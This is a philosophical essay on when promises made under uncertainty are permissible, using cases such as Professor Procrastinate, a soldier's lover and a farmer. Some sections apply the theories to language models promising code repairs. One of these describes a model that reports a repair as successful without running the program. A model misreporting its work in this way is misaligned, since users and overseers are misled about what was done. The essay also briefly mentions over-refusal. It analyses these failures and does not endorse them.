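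These two uses are hard to keep apart. In his 2012 paper, Marušić explains difficulty in terms of how likely the agent is to fail, so someone who asks how difficult waiting will be seems to be asking for a prediction. A reviewer of his 2015 book *Evidence and Agency* suggests that he understand difficulty as effort instead. Moving a heavy dresser takes a lot of effort, although you may be quite sure you can do it.

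But judging by effort leads to the wrong advice in the hardest cases, as the reviewer points out. A gambler may accept that quitting would take less effort if he stayed out of the casino, but be willing to work harder to keep his friends there. The obvious reply is that he will fail, but he can't take that into account without predicting his own behaviour. Rioux makes a similar point about someone who has given up coffee but likes the idea of facing the espresso machine every morning. If she already believes that she will succeed, getting rid of the machine looks like a needless sacrifice. Marušić concedes that people who take precautions against their own weakness have to look at themselves as an observer would, but he thinks this is necessary only in some situations.

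### What Procrastinate may tell the student

Jackson and Pargetter stipulate that Professor Procrastinate will put off the review, but in Marušić's version of the case she only has evidence that she will. Marušić allows her to promise provided she takes her record seriously when she plans how to write the review, and comes to believe through that planning that she will write it. Her plan doesn't have to outweigh her record, as long as it makes her success credible.

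Suppose Procrastinate, who has written five of twenty reviews, plans to block the internet every morning and send a colleague one page a day. An outsider who knew all this might put her chances of writing the next review at 50 percent. On Marušić's view, she may be able to promise to write it, because the plan is credible and the review matters.

D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, think this standard is far too low. If she writes nothing, and the student has made no other arrangements, he can fairly rebuke her for having promised at all. Marušić expects this complaint and says she could defend herself by explaining how important she judged the review to be. D'Cruz and Kalef answer that its importance gives her a reason to strive or resolve to write it, but not to invite someone else to rely on her. They distinguish striving, intending and promising. If she strives to write the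 review, she makes a serious attempt. If she intends to write it, she also believes she has a good chance of succeeding. If she promises to write it, she communicates a confident form of that belief to the student.

The same distinction applies to the lover. If thinking about the statistics would weaken her resolve, she may do well to avoid it while she is only deciding whether to wait. But she owes it to the soldier to consider them before *promising* to wait.

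This is a serious objection to Marušić, because his argument is about what the promisor may believe. Procrastinate can settle whether she writes the review by deciding to write it, but the student can't, so he has to plan his week around what she will do. Her reasons for writing, however good, don't help him much if she tends not to act on them. Even a sincere promise might leave him worse informed than "no" would have.

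Marušić, drawing on P. F. Strawson, replies that there is something wrong with treating other people as objects of prediction, just as there is with treating oneself that way, so trusting a promisor isn't the same as working out the odds. But he doesn't think we should trust everybody. If an unfaithful lover swears it will never happen again, we should believe it only if the lover is trustworthy. The reviewer of *Evidence and Agency* asks how anyone could find that out except by looking into the lover's honesty, character and past conduct, which are the same things we would look into to find out whether the lover was reliable.

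#### Perhaps the evidence is better than it looks

D'Cruz and Kalef allow that the lover may sometimes promise to wait, even if two-thirds of people fail to. She might know something about herself or the relationship that sets her apart from them, and this can be real evidence even if she couldn't explain it to anyone else. Or she might have a plan that differs from the plans that usually fail. In either case, her promise doesn't go against her evidence. If she has no such knowledge or plan, her promise is irresponsible.

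The reviewer makes a similar point about Procrastinate. If blocking the internet raised her chances to 95 percent, nearly everyone would let her promise. But she would no longer be promising against the evidence, because the plan would be new evidence and would make her old record a poor guide. To show that a responsible promise can go against the evidence, Marušić needs a case in which the plan is good enough to justify the promise but not good enough to change what an outsider should expect. The professor with a 50 percent chance is such a case, and in that case the student's complaint is hard to answer.

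Brinkerhoff (2021) argues in *The Promising Puzzle* that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic, but that our evidence often supports believing we will do something that many others, or we ourselves, have failed to do. In those cases, we may promise. Many vows and resolutions would then be permissible without any special theory of belief.

But nearly everyone would like this to be true of themselves. If 67 of every 100 couples fail to wait, and 90 of the 100 think they have special grounds for confidence, then at least 57 of those 90 are wrong. D'Cruz and Kalef accept that wishful thinking easily distorts such judgements and say that a responsible promisor will watch for it. She could do this by asking whether the people who failed would have given the same reasons for thinking they were different.

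#### How large a chance is significant?

D'Cruz and Kalef object to promising when there is a "significant chance" of failure, but they don't give a figure. They say a warning is meant to let the promisee make other plans, so one natural reading is that a chance of failure is significant when a promisee who knew about it would want to prepare for it. With the values used earlier, the threshold is one failure in six, so a professor who fails one time in ten may promise outright. If a missing review would end the student's career, he would want a backup even for a much smaller risk, and the professor would have to warn him.

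Beddor would judge her more harshly. If she knows that she might not write the review, she doesn't know that she will, so she shouldn't promise to. This view fits the way people talk, since "I promise to write it, but I might not" sounds as bad from a fairly reliable professor as from Procrastinate. But it doesn't explain what the student has to complain about if he would have made no other arrangements even without the promise.

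All of these rules have exceptions for emergencies. A child in a burning building might refuse to jump unless you promise to catch her, and D'Cruz and Kalef agree that you may promise even if you aren't sure you can. Beddor treats the smoker who promises his wife that he will quit in much the same way. The promise gives him an extra incentive to quit, so he may have a good reason to make it. But it would still be defective, like saying it will rain tomorrow when you have no idea whether it will, because someone will pay you a million dollars to say so.

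### Hope in place of belief

Rioux tries to keep what is attractive in Marušić's position without letting anyone believe against the evidence. Rioux considers Betsy, who has repeatedly tried and failed to become athletic and now decides to run a marathon. Betsy thinks her chances are low, but she believes neither that she will run it nor that she won't. Yet she hires an expensive coach, finds a running partner and tries several training plans. When people ask why, she says that she hopes to run. Rioux thinks it implausible to call such a person insincere or half-hearted.

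Hope, in this sense, means wanting something, believing it is possible, and habitually attending to that possibility instead of the odds. A person who focuses on how she *might* succeed is more likely to look for methods she hasn't tried. Betsy can also plan for failure without giving up. She might put some money aside for next year's race, as long as she can still pay this year's coach. Marušić argues that someone who is committed to a plan but doubts she will carry it out is in an incoherent position, because she can plan neither as if she will succeed nor as if she will fail. Rioux replies that she can have a main plan and a second plan that applies only if the main one fails.

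Rioux's argument is about decisions, and it doesn't extend easily to promises. Betsy says "I have decided to run" rather than "I will run", and she can leave the outcome open because nobody else depends on it. The soldier wants to hear "I will wait", which is the kind of statement Betsy avoids. Telling him "I've decided to wait, and I hope I will" would be honest, and it might describe as serious a commitment as anyone could make, but it would give him less than "I promise to wait".

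The hope view therefore strengthens D'Cruz and Kalef's side of the dispute. A main attraction of Marušić's view was that evidentialists seemed unable to make sense of serious commitment to difficult things. If Procrastinate can commit herself wholeheartedly to the review while admitting that she may not finish it, she can take the task seriously without believing against the evidence. She would need to believe against the evidence only if she wanted to promise the review without a warning.

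### When a promise is a lie

A promise can be irresponsible without being a lie. Some philosophers hold that no promise can be a lie, because lying requires asserting something, and someone who says "I promise that I will repair your car" has made a promise, whatever he intends. Marsili (2016) disagrees in *Lying by promising*, arguing that anyone who promises to do something also asserts that they will do it, and so expresses both an intention and a belief. On this account, a promise is a lie if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it or believes that he won't.

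Marsili tested this on ordinary English speakers, using short stories in which a man called Coco makes a promise to Baba. In one pair of stories, Coco promises not to drink at a party. In the other pair, he is a mechanic who promises to repair Baba's car by next week. In the first experiment, 166 people in the United States each read one story and said whether Coco had lied.

| Coco's promise | Does he intend to keep it? | Does he expect to keep it? | Readers who called it a lie |
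|---|---|---|---|
| Not to drink | No | No | 38 of 40 |
| Not to drink | No | Yes: he is almost certain that the hosts won't serve alcohol | 40 of 44 |
| To repair the car | No | No | 39 of 41 |
| To repair the car | Yes | No: he is almost certain that the damage is too serious | 30 of 41 |

Most readers thought that Coco lied even when he lacked only the intention or only the belief. A smaller majority, 73 percent, called the well-meaning mechanic a liar. Marsili suggests that readers may have judged him less harshly because he meant to do his best.

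Perhaps some readers would have preferred a milder verdict than a flat yes or no. In another experiment, 104 people rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that Coco had lied. Of the 25 who read about the drinker who expected to stay sober, 21 agreed at least somewhat, as did 22 of the 25 who read about the well-meaning mechanic. Another 55 people could say separately whether Coco had said something deceptive and whether he had lied. Of these, 24 of 26 still called the drinker's promise a lie, and 26 of 29 said the same of the mechanic's.

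These samples are small, but their results agree and count heavily against the idea that good intentions are enough for an honest promise. They are less informative about Procrastinate, because the mechanic is *almost certain* to fail, and he will fail because of the damage to the car, not because he can't make himself work on it. Marsili avoided a story about weakness of will partly because he thinks nobody can rationally intend to refrain from something that is up to them while believing that they will do it anyway. Many smokers who promise to quit seem to be in that state of mind, rational or not, but no reader was asked whether they are lying.

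For less extreme doubts, Marsili counts a statement as sincere if the speaker is more confident that it is true than that it is false. A professor who puts her chances at 66 percent therefore doesn't lie when she says "I'll write it", although she fails Marušić's sincerity condition if she doesn't outright believe that she will. Procrastinate does lie if she accepts what her record shows. If she has talked herself into believing that this time she will write, she isn't lying on either account, but the student is just as badly off. So an honest promisor has to form her belief with some care and report it truthfully.

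### When the evidence is a count of the agent's own failures

The lover's evidence comes from other couples, and Procrastinate's comes from twenty reviews that she agreed to at different times and for different people. Both can say that this time is different, and sometimes they will be right. A language model that failed thirty of two hundred test runs has less basis for saying this. If it began those runs with "I'll fix this for you", as it does with users, then its 15 percent failure rate already includes any effect of the commitment. Brinkerhoff's point could still help if the user's request is easier than the test tasks, but that would need evidence too, such as a better record on short repairs.

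Suppose the model is 85 percent confident, in line with its record. "I'll fix this" is then not a lie by Marsili's standard. By D'Cruz and Kalef's, the verdict depends on whether a 15 percent chance of failure is significant for this user. Beddor's rule forbids the promise, and might forbid it even for a far more reliable model. You can't reasonably think you know that your lottery ticket will lose, although it almost certainly will. A model that fails one run in a thousand, and has no other evidence about the present run, seems to be in the same position.

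People seldom face this difficulty, largely because nobody has counted their failures. It would be odd for an agent to lose the right to promise because someone had measured its reliability, so a sensible version of the rule should tolerate a known chance of failure if it is small enough. Beddor allows that a promise becomes more appropriate as the possibility of failure becomes more remote and less foreseeable. A measured failure rate of one in a thousand makes failure remote but still foreseeable to anyone who has read the test results.

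Marušić's defence would let the model decline to treat its failure rate as a prediction of what it will do, but only for tasks where it would fail only if it stopped trying. A model may also fail while still working on a task, because it misreads an error message or gets an unlucky random draw. Such failures resemble the lottery for marathon places, and by Marušić's own account no agent can remove them by deciding to succeed. The defence more plausibly covers a model that stops halfway through a repair it could have finished, since nothing outside the model got in the way.

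Even then, the defence requires a practical point of view, from which "What shall I do?" is a different question from "What will happen?" The lover has this point of view because she weighs her reasons for waiting and, if temptation comes in six months, will remember what she decided and why. It is disputed whether a language model weighs reasons or only produces text that describes weighing them. The promised work may also fall to a later run of the model that has no record of the conversation, and nothing the model decides during the conversation can settle what that run will do. If the model lacks a practical point of view, only the second question remains, and answering it with a failure rate is not bad faith.

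The company that deploys the model is in any case an observer of what the model does. It can decide to improve the model, but it can only predict how the present version will handle tomorrow's requests. If the model tells users "I'll fix this", the company therefore can't defend that promise by pointing out how important the repairs were.

D'Cruz and Kalef's objection carries over to the model most easily, because it concerns what a promise invites other people to do rather than what the promisor believes. Suppose the company knows about the thirty failures but a user doesn't. She has read only "I'll fix this", so she lets the model change her only copy of the working code. If she had known about the failures, she would have saved another copy first.

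## Does it matter why the agent would fail?

In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Liberman argues that a professor may make a promise if she fears that illness might stop her from keeping it, but not if she seriously doubts her own resolve. To a probabilist, by contrast, it makes no difference whether she breaks the promise because she falls ill or because she can't be bothered.

The argument relies on four conditions that any permissible promise must meet:

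1. *Permissible content.* The promised act, and the means the promisor plans to use, must be morally acceptable. An accountant may not promise to help you cheat on your taxes.
2. *No deception.* The promise must not lead people to believe something false. A candidate for student council president fails this condition if he promises everyone free pizza and has no intention of buying any.
3. *Good faith.* The promisor's commitment must be firm enough to survive a better offer. Suppose you promise to go to a friend's party, and intend to go, but would drop it if you heard of a cooler one. You aren't lying about your intention, but your promise is in bad faith.
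4. *Realistic self-assessment.* The promisor must blamelessly believe that she will be able to do what she promises. A teacher can realistically promise to grade ten papers in a day, but not a hundred.

### Losing the farm or giving it away

In Liberman's main example, a farmer, MacDonald, promises to give his daughter his farm within a few years. The government may build a highway, and one possible route crosses his land. This is *external uncertainty*, or doubt about whether circumstances will allow the promised act. MacDonald can still meet all four conditions. Giving his daughter the farm is permissible, and he doesn't deceive her if she knows about the highway or he tells her. His doubts about the government are not evidence of how committed he is and don't involve overrating himself.

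Now suppose there is no highway. MacDonald thinks his daughter would run the farm better than his son, but his friends believe farming is men's work and jeer at him for trusting her with it. He knows he may yield to this pressure and give the farm to his son. This is *internal uncertainty*, or doubt about whether he will do what he promises. If he worries because he is only half committed, he promises in bad faith. If he is wholly committed but still expects that he may give in, Liberman says his view of himself is unrealistic. He is not permitted to promise in either case.

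MacDonald's promise is acceptable if he warns his daughter about the highway, but warning her about his friends isn't enough. He would no longer be deceiving her, but "The farm is yours, unless my friends laugh at me" still shows too little commitment. Feeling sure of himself doesn't help either, because most people think they are better than they really are, and MacDonald might have no doubts only because he overestimates his resolve. Liberman holds that people should know about this bias and correct for it, and that a promise based on it is unrealistic.

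Tiny doubts about whether you will keep a promise don't make it wrong to promise. A skilled driver can promise to pick you up at the airport despite a minute chance that the traffic will give her a nervous breakdown. How much doubt is acceptable depends mainly on how much the promise matters to the promisee, including whether she is relying on it or has already done her share of a bargain. A promisor can also raise the level of confidence she needs by promising solemnly or in public.

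Many promises involve both kinds of doubt. A candidate who promises to cut the deficit needs the cooperation of other politicians, which is outside her control, and she must also resist pressure from donors. Liberman concludes that many campaign promises are impermissible, considered as promises. But politicians might still do better to make them, because the promises help voters predict what candidates will do and hold them to account.

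### Does self-doubt show weak commitment?

Liberman argues that if MacDonald were more committed, he would worry less about his friends. That is often true, but people also worry because they remember how they acted in the past. Suppose two farmers have the same friends. One has never thought about what the friends might say. The other remembers giving in to them before, so he visits a lawyer this week and signs the farm over. The second farmer doubts himself more, yet he seems more committed. Ulysses also had his crew tie him to the mast because he doubted himself, and we wouldn't call him half-hearted for it.

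Liberman can reply that such a person fails the realism condition instead. Ulysses knew that his resolve would waver, so it would have been unrealistic for him simply to promise his crew that he would avoid the Sirens. But the condition concerns whether the promisor believes she will be *able* to do the act. MacDonald is sure that he will be able to sign the deed, and doubts only whether he *will*. He may also be judging himself accurately, if he thinks he has a one-in-five chance of giving in and that is the true figure. And if Rioux is right, MacDonald can commit himself wholeheartedly while leaving open whether he will succeed.

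Requiring MacDonald to believe that he *will* hand over the farm would rule out this promise. But it would also rule out the promise threatened by the highway, if the threat is serious enough, and Liberman wants to allow that promise. The condition would instead have to require the promisor to believe that she will do the act *unless she has a good excuse not to*.

Liberman's account of excuses supports this version. A candidate who misses a speech because she has laryngitis is excused, but one who misses it because she was tired and took a nap is not. Likewise, MacDonald wrongs his daughter if he gives in to his friends, but not if the government takes the farm. So when he promises despite doubting his own resolve, he knowingly risks wronging her, however committed he is.

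This is a good reason to treat the two promises differently, but it doesn't help his daughter plan. A 20 percent chance that the government will take the farm leaves her as exposed as a 20 percent chance that her father will give it away. In both cases, she needs to know the figure before she turns down other work.

Like Hieronymi, Liberman advises people who doubt their resolve to bind themselves. In 2008 Carmen Trutanich, a candidate for city attorney of Los Angeles, promised not to run for higher office during his term. He pledged that if he did, he would take out a full-page newspaper advertisement calling himself a liar. He ran for district attorney in 2012 but never took out the advertisement. Liberman suggests that Trutanich could have given the newspaper the money in 2008, with permission to print the advertisement if he ran and instructions to return the money if he didn't.

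### Lapses of memory and attention

A professor who forgets about a review fails because of something in herself rather than in her circumstances, even though she hasn't given in to temptation and might have written it gladly if she had remembered. Liberman counts doubts about one's physical or mental capabilities as internal or external depending on whether one can control those capabilities.

Once the professor has forgotten the deadline, she can't remember it just by deciding to, but when she made the promise, she could have put it in her calendar. Whether a capability is within someone's control therefore depends on which time we consider. For promises, the natural time is when she gives her word, because she can still take precautions or decline. If she knows she is forgetful and doesn't use a calendar, her uncertainty looks internal. If she has a head injury and still forgets things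 after setting three reminders, it looks external, and she may promise as long as she warns the student.

Attention works in much the same way. In one of Liberman's examples, a teacher expects to grade ten papers today because she graded ten yesterday. She hasn't noticed that she tends to be unfocused on rainy days, and today it is raining. Liberman counts her expectation as realistic, because a realistic expectation doesn't require perfect self-knowledge. Once she has noticed the pattern, though, she can't promise to grade ten papers on a rainy day unless she does something to stay focused, such as working in the library.

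Another of Liberman's examples is harder to reconcile with the control test. Someone who is new to city driving and doubts that she can cope with a crowded airport counts as internally uncertain. But her doubt comes from a lack of skill that she can't fix by this afternoon, however determined she is. Her uncertainty therefore seems external under the control test, which would allow her to promise with a warning. More plausibly, a serious lack of skill counts against promising whether or not she could have done anything about it.

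### Four ways a language model can fail

Suppose a user asks a language model to repair the program that takes orders for her shop. It replies, "I'll fix it and check that it works." The model might then fail for any of these reasons:

- *A missing capability.* It has no way to run the program, so it can't check the repair.
- *An unlucky sample.* It usually makes this repair correctly, but this time a random draw sets it on the wrong approach and it never recovers.
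- *A trained tendency.* It can run the program, but its training has left it prone to report success without doing so.
- *A changed environment.* While it is working, the company that processes the shop's payments shuts down the service that the program uses.

The changed environment is most like the highway case. The model didn't cause the change, and the repair may be impossible without the payment service. If such changes are common, the user should hear about the risk beforehand. But the change excuses the model only from doing what it prevents. If the payment company offers a replacement that needs ten more lines of code, a model that gives up has no better excuse than a farmer who finds the paperwork tedious.

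A missing capability is also outside the model's control, since the model can't gain access to a computer by resolving to have it. Under the control test, it therefore counts the same as bad weather. But promising to run the program is still a mistake, for the same reason that the new driver shouldn't promise a trip to the airport. Without any means of running the program, the promise is as impossible to keep as Liberman's most extreme example of an unrealistic promise, promising someone the actual moon. The model can often avoid this mistake by checking which tools it has before it answers.

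The trained tendency looks most like weak will, because it recurs and nothing prevents the model from running the program. Training produced the tendency, but MacDonald's upbringing may likewise have produced his susceptibility to his friends, and that alone doesn't excuse him. But weak will normally involves giving up a resolution under temptation, and it is unclear whether a model has resolutions or feels temptation. Under the control test, the behaviour is controllable if adding "run the program before you report" to the model's instructions stops the failures. If no instruction makes any difference, the tendency is more like the professor's head injury.

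Liberman's distinction doesn't clearly settle the case of the unlucky sample. The model can't choose its random draws any more than MacDonald can choose the route of the highway. But the draws are part of how the model arrives at everything it does, whereas the highway is no part of MacDonald. Suppose that in one run out of twenty, a draw leads the model to write "This is good enough" and stop halfway. We could accurately describe this as bad luck in the draw or as the model giving up, and the distinction gives us no way to choose between these descriptions. It is easier to judge whether the model could have reduced the risk. If it could have caught the mistake with a quick test and didn't run one, bad luck does little to excuse the failure.

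These answers change if the promise belongs to the company that deploys the model, because the company controls more.

| Cause of failure | What the model can do | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing capability | Find out before it answers | Supply the tool |
| Unlucky sample | Check its work and try again | Build in checks and further attempts |
| Trained tendency | Follow a corrective instruction, if that works | Retrain the model or withdraw it |
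| Changed environment | Adapt, if it can | Watch for changes and warn users |

A tendency that the model can't overcome creates external uncertainty for the model, but the uncertainty may be internal for the company. If the company knows that its model often reports repairs it hasn't checked, and doesn't fix this because retraining is expensive, the company's promise to users is as bad as MacDonald's promise to his daughter.

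### Does a good record show that the agent can do it?

Suppose the model has made this kind of repair in 170 of 200 test runs. Can it do so in the run the user is about to start? If it can't, it has no obligation to make the repair, on the principle that "ought" implies "can", even if it has promised to.

Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends the principle that "ought" implies "can" by arguing that an obligation to do something is a reason to do it, and that people have reasons to do only what they can do. Vranas takes "can" to mean having both the ability and the opportunity. The ability consists of the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge, and it needn't make success likely. A chess player with a game scheduled can beat her opponent even if he usually beats her.

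On this account, a model that made the repair in only 20 of 200 runs might still be able to make it, and so might be obligated to. But promising the repair without warning that it might fail would be reckless. A promisor therefore can't defend a promise just by showing that she was able to keep it.

What someone can do also changes with time. In one of Vranas's examples, a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine o'clock boards a plane to Seattle at half past eight. Some philosophers say he is still obligated to marry her at nine. Vranas thinks this obligation expires as soon as the man can't fulfil it and that new ones, such as an obligation to apologise, take its place.

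To support this view, Vranas imagines that you have promised to return a rare book to a friend by nine, but have left it in a distant country. At half past eight you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which would suit your friend nearly as well. You ought to buy it and give it to her, but you don't owe her both copies, so your obligation to return the original must already have expired. Similarly, a model that discovers halfway through a repair that it can't finish no longer has to finish it, but it should at least tell the user at once. However, Bradley argues in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* that the meaning of "ought" varies with context and that the principle is false in many contexts.

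#### One success and many

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes two kinds of ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the *general ability* to serve. She also has the *specific ability* when she is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball. The model's 170 successes are good evidence of a general ability, but the user needs the model to have the specific ability to repair her program today.

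Succeeding at something once isn't enough to show even a general ability to do it. Anthony Kenny pointed out that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. For the same reason, a video of a model making one difficult repair doesn't justify a promise that it will make the next one.

Kenny also noted that you can pick a card that is red or black from a face-down pack, but you can't pick a red one on request. An agent should take this difference into account when making promises. Suppose the model has an independent 30 percent chance of repairing each of a program's ten faults. It has about a 97 percent chance of repairing at least one (1 − 0.7^10), so it could reasonably promise that, but it shouldn't promise to repair any particular fault.

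Other philosophers think that a single success does show some kind of ability. J. L. Austin held that if a golfer sinks a putt, it follows that he was able to sink it. Boylan (2019) observes in *Abilities and Success* that we have to concede this after a success, but that someone who says "I can surf that wave" beforehand is making a much stronger claim, that surfing the wave is within their control.

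Mandelkern (2024) argues in *Chance, Ability, and Control* from judgements of probability that success does entail ability and that ability doesn't require control. Suppose a poor darts player is about to throw. If someone asks how likely it is that she can hit the bull's-eye with this dart, "not very" seems a better answer than "there's no chance". But if ability required control, there would be no chance that she can hit it, since she plainly has no control over where the dart lands.

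*Ability, control, and chance* treats "can" as ambiguous between a weak sense and a strong one. Only the strong sense requires control, which depends on what the agent knows. This fits Kenny's cards, because anyone can turn over a red card in the weak sense, but nobody knows which card to choose. Promisors need to be able to keep their promises in the strong sense, because they make them before the outcome is known and the promisee wants something she can count on, not something that may turn out to have been possible.

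#### Ability as a rate of success

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) defines an agent as having the ability to do something if and only if it does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to. Which situations are relevant and how high a proportion is enough depend on context. Jaster compares a weather forecaster who is right 99 percent of the time with one who is right only 55 percent of the time. The first is better on this definition, but the two would be equally able if ability were just the possibility of success.

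The definition mentions intentions, which language models may not have. But Jaster also allows for abilities that don't involve intentions, which depend on how often something happens in response to whatever would make its happening a success. For a model, we can count how often it makes the repair when a user asks.

Jaster distinguishes the proportion that matters from the agent's track record, which covers only actual attempts and is just evidence of that proportion. A model that passed 170 of 200 tests on short programs may still lack the ability to repair this user's long one. The required proportion also varies. An 85 percent success rate may be enough for a hobby website but not for a program that calculates drug doses, so "I can fix that" could be true when the model says it to one user and false when it says it to another.

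We could also count only situations exactly like the present one, including every random draw. That leaves a single situation, in which the model either succeeds or fails. Jaster calls this a *particular ability*, and an agent that tries and fails never had it. If "ought" implied this kind of ability, nobody who tried to keep a promise and failed would have been obligated to keep it. So obligations must require a broader kind of ability. Particular ability also can't help a promisor decide whether to promise, because she can't tell whether she has it until she has tried.

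The kind of ability that best fits Procrastinate is what Jaster calls a *conative ability*, which we assess by holding the whole situation fixed except for what the agent is motivated to do. A woman who stays out of the pool because she doesn't want to get her hair wet can still swim, and in the same sense Procrastinate can write the review and MacDonald can sign the deed. Their lack of resolve doesn't make them unable to keep their promises, so it doesn't excuse them.

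But sometimes a person can't even form the intention. Keith Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of red sweets when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, but he can't choose to. If we hold his aversion fixed, Jaster's definition implies that he is unable to take one, because he doesn't intend to in any relevant situation. If he can't do anything about the aversion, a doubt based on it is external by Liberman's control test.

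Whether MacDonald's uncertainty is internal therefore depends on whether he merely tends to give in to his friends or can't choose to defy them. Even he may find it hard to tell. If he says he can't stand up to them, his daughter can reasonably ask whether he has ever tried.

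## Should an unreliable agent refuse, promise to try, or state the odds?

MacDonald has several options between promising his daughter the farm outright and promising her nothing. He could say he intends to give it to her, promise to try, promise it on a condition, or promise it and tell her how likely he is to back down. He could also promise her something smaller, such as one field. Procrastinate has the same choices when the student asks for a review. Each answer commits her to something different and gives the student a different basis for planning and complaint.

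### Refusing, or only stating an intention

A refusal commits Procrastinate to nothing and sends the student to someone else. Its cost is the reviews she would have written. (An AI system that turns down work it could have done has the same fault, known as over-refusal.)

She can also refuse to promise without refusing to do the work. In February 1973 the Vietnamese negotiator Lê Đức Thọ pressed Henry Kissinger to promise that landmines would be cleared faster. "I can't promise what I don't know," Kissinger replied. Beddor cites the exchange as evidence that people treat not knowing as a good enough reason not to promise. Kissinger refused to promise speed, but he could still intend to get the mines cleared.

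Likewise, Procrastinate can say "I can't promise, but I intend to write it". If she then changes her mind, she hasn't broken her word, though she should tell the student promptly in case he was hoping she would write it. But she must say "I intend to write it" rather than "I'll write it". In an example of Beddor's, someone making small talk mentions that he'll be at a baseball game tomorrow. If he doesn't go, his friend has little to complain about. If she had told him how important it was that they meet, the same words would give her a real complaint when he didn't go, and might even be a promise. A student with a job talk coming up also has a lot at stake, so he will hear "I'll write it" as a promise even if she never uses the word.

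### Promising to try

Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, argues that when an act is entirely up to you, promising only to try is always wrong, because it presents your choice as if it depended on circumstances. He gives the example of telling the person you love, "I promise to try to be faithful to you." It makes sense to promise to try to meet someone at two if your train might be late, because the train could stop you. Nothing can stop you from being faithful in that way, since you will fail only if you give up trying. So promising only to try suggests either that you aren't prepared to keep trying or that something else might make you unfaithful.

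Marušić thinks this often happens even when the act is only partly up to you. Liberman's *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes him as saying that someone who promises to try to come to your party, without saying what might keep him away, in effect reserves the right not to come.

It is also unclear what a promise to try requires, and whether the soldier's lover could keep one without waiting. Pruss (2020) argues that promising to try is a different kind of speech act from promising, rather than a promise to perform an act of trying. Suppose you promise to try to call a friend tomorrow, and tomorrow you call him by accident. If you had promised an act of trying, you would have to call again on purpose, which is silly. On one natural reading, a promise to try is still aimed at the phone call, and "try" limits what you must answer for if the call doesn't happen. Procrastinate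 would then have to do what someone who wanted the review finished would do, including starting again if the first draft went badly.

#### The car, the luger and the confessional

D'Cruz and Kalef defend promises to try with a series of cases. In the simplest, you ask a friend whose car often won't start to meet you at the station at five. If he promises outright and the car fails, you can blame him for promising, whereas if he promises to try, you know to look up a taxi number. By saying "try", he warns you about risks that wouldn't excuse him for breaking an outright promise. He doesn't need the weaker promise to cover an earthquake, because that would excuse him either way.

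In another case, the young daughter of an Olympic luger begs her mother to promise to win the gold medal. The mother promises to try. She is committed to winning, but she can't control how fast the other competitors are. The cause of failure can also be internal to the promisor. Frank, who has broken your favourite teapot, asks you to promise not to be furious. You can reasonably promise only to try to control your anger, because people can't switch anger off at will.

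Marušić could accept all of these, since none of the outcomes is entirely up to the promisor. The child in the confessional is a harder case for him, because whether she lies is up to her. She wants to promise never to lie again, doubts that she can do so responsibly, and promises to try. D'Cruz and Kalef think she may be completely committed to honesty even though she knows that hardly anyone gets through life without lying.

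Marušić could reply that every lie she tells will be a choice, and that "try" makes it sound like an accident. But the priest knows how people come to tell lies, so she isn't hiding anything from him. A promise to try hides a choice only if it misleads the other person about what might go wrong. Procrastinate can avoid misleading anyone by naming the cause: "I'll try, but I put things off, and that's what would stop me." This answers the charge of concealment, but not the charge that she isn't committed enough.

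D'Cruz and Kalef answer that charge with the example of a piano student whose teacher demands that she promise to practise three hours a day until a recital. She promises to try. She isn't fully committed, but they think she is entitled to decide which of her projects get her full effort, because willpower is limited. How much commitment someone can demand therefore depends on the relationship. The soldier can perhaps expect more than a promise to try, but a student asking a favour of a professor usually can't.

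D'Cruz and Kalef concede one case to Marušić. A car salesman takes a small deposit on Friday and says he'll *try* to hold the car until Monday. This is evasive, because turning away another buyer takes little willpower. He is using the language of promises to hurry the customer along, and they say he hasn't made a promise. Procrastinate could resemble either the child or the salesman. She is being honest about a difficulty if she says "I'll try" because she struggles with deadlines, but she is keeping her options open if she says it because a more interesting paper might turn up.

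Liberman is stricter. A surgeon may promise to try to make an operation succeed, but someone who doubts only her own resolve should never fall back on "try". D'Cruz and Kalef, by contrast, think that until Procrastinate has her procrastination under control, she should promise *only* to try. A promise to try is better for the student than an outright promise because it warns him, but it gives him little to rely on. D'Cruz and Kalef themselves say that even someone who might fail to try, perhaps because of severe depression, may still promise to try, since such a promise ordinarily invites little reliance.

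A promise to try also has what D'Cruz and Kalef call a "fudge factor", because it is very hard to know whether you have tried your utmost. If Procrastinate promises the review and puts it off, she knows she is in the wrong, but if she only promised to try, she can decide that two unhappy evenings at her desk were enough. The student can't check either, just as voters can't easily tell whether a politician tried to cut the deficit. Procrastinate could reduce this problem by saying what trying will involve, such as an hour on the paper every morning this week. She would then be promising something definite, and would know each morning whether she had done it.

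### Promising on a condition, or promising less

"I'll take you on a picnic if it's sunny" is a perfectly good promise, but Liberman points out that it creates no obligation on a cloudy day. The promisor doesn't owe an apology or even have to think about the picnic. By contrast, if a candidate promises outright to speak at a rally and misses it to take an injured cyclist to hospital, she did have an obligation to speak, but a more important one outweighed it.

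A conditional promise therefore gives the promisee no claim in the circumstances it excludes. This is fine for picnics, but not when a politician promises to refuse corporate donations as long as she can be re-elected without them. Voters wanted her to refuse the money even when refusing was hard, and her condition excludes those cases.

Conditions can also be hard to state. D'Cruz and Kalef ask which conditions the piano student could attach to her promise. She might lose focus after two hours, have a chemistry exam the next day, or start to feel depressed by so much time alone. Any list would leave something out or excuse too much, so they think a promise to try suits her better.

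Marušić argues that adding a condition to a promise doesn't solve the problem of temptation. If the lover promises to wait unless she hears that the soldier has died, she still has to resist every temptation, so she is still promising against the evidence. If she promises to wait unless she meets someone else, she has hardly committed herself to anything. Procrastinate faces the same dilemma, because "unless I'm called for jury duty" doesn't cover her habit of delay, and "unless I put it off" leaves her committed to nothing.

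A conditional promise is more useful when the condition is an external event that both people can soon observe. If Procrastinate says "I'll write it if Wednesday's committee meeting falls through, and I'll email you that morning", the student may lose two days he could have spent looking for another reader, but not the whole week.

#### A smaller promise

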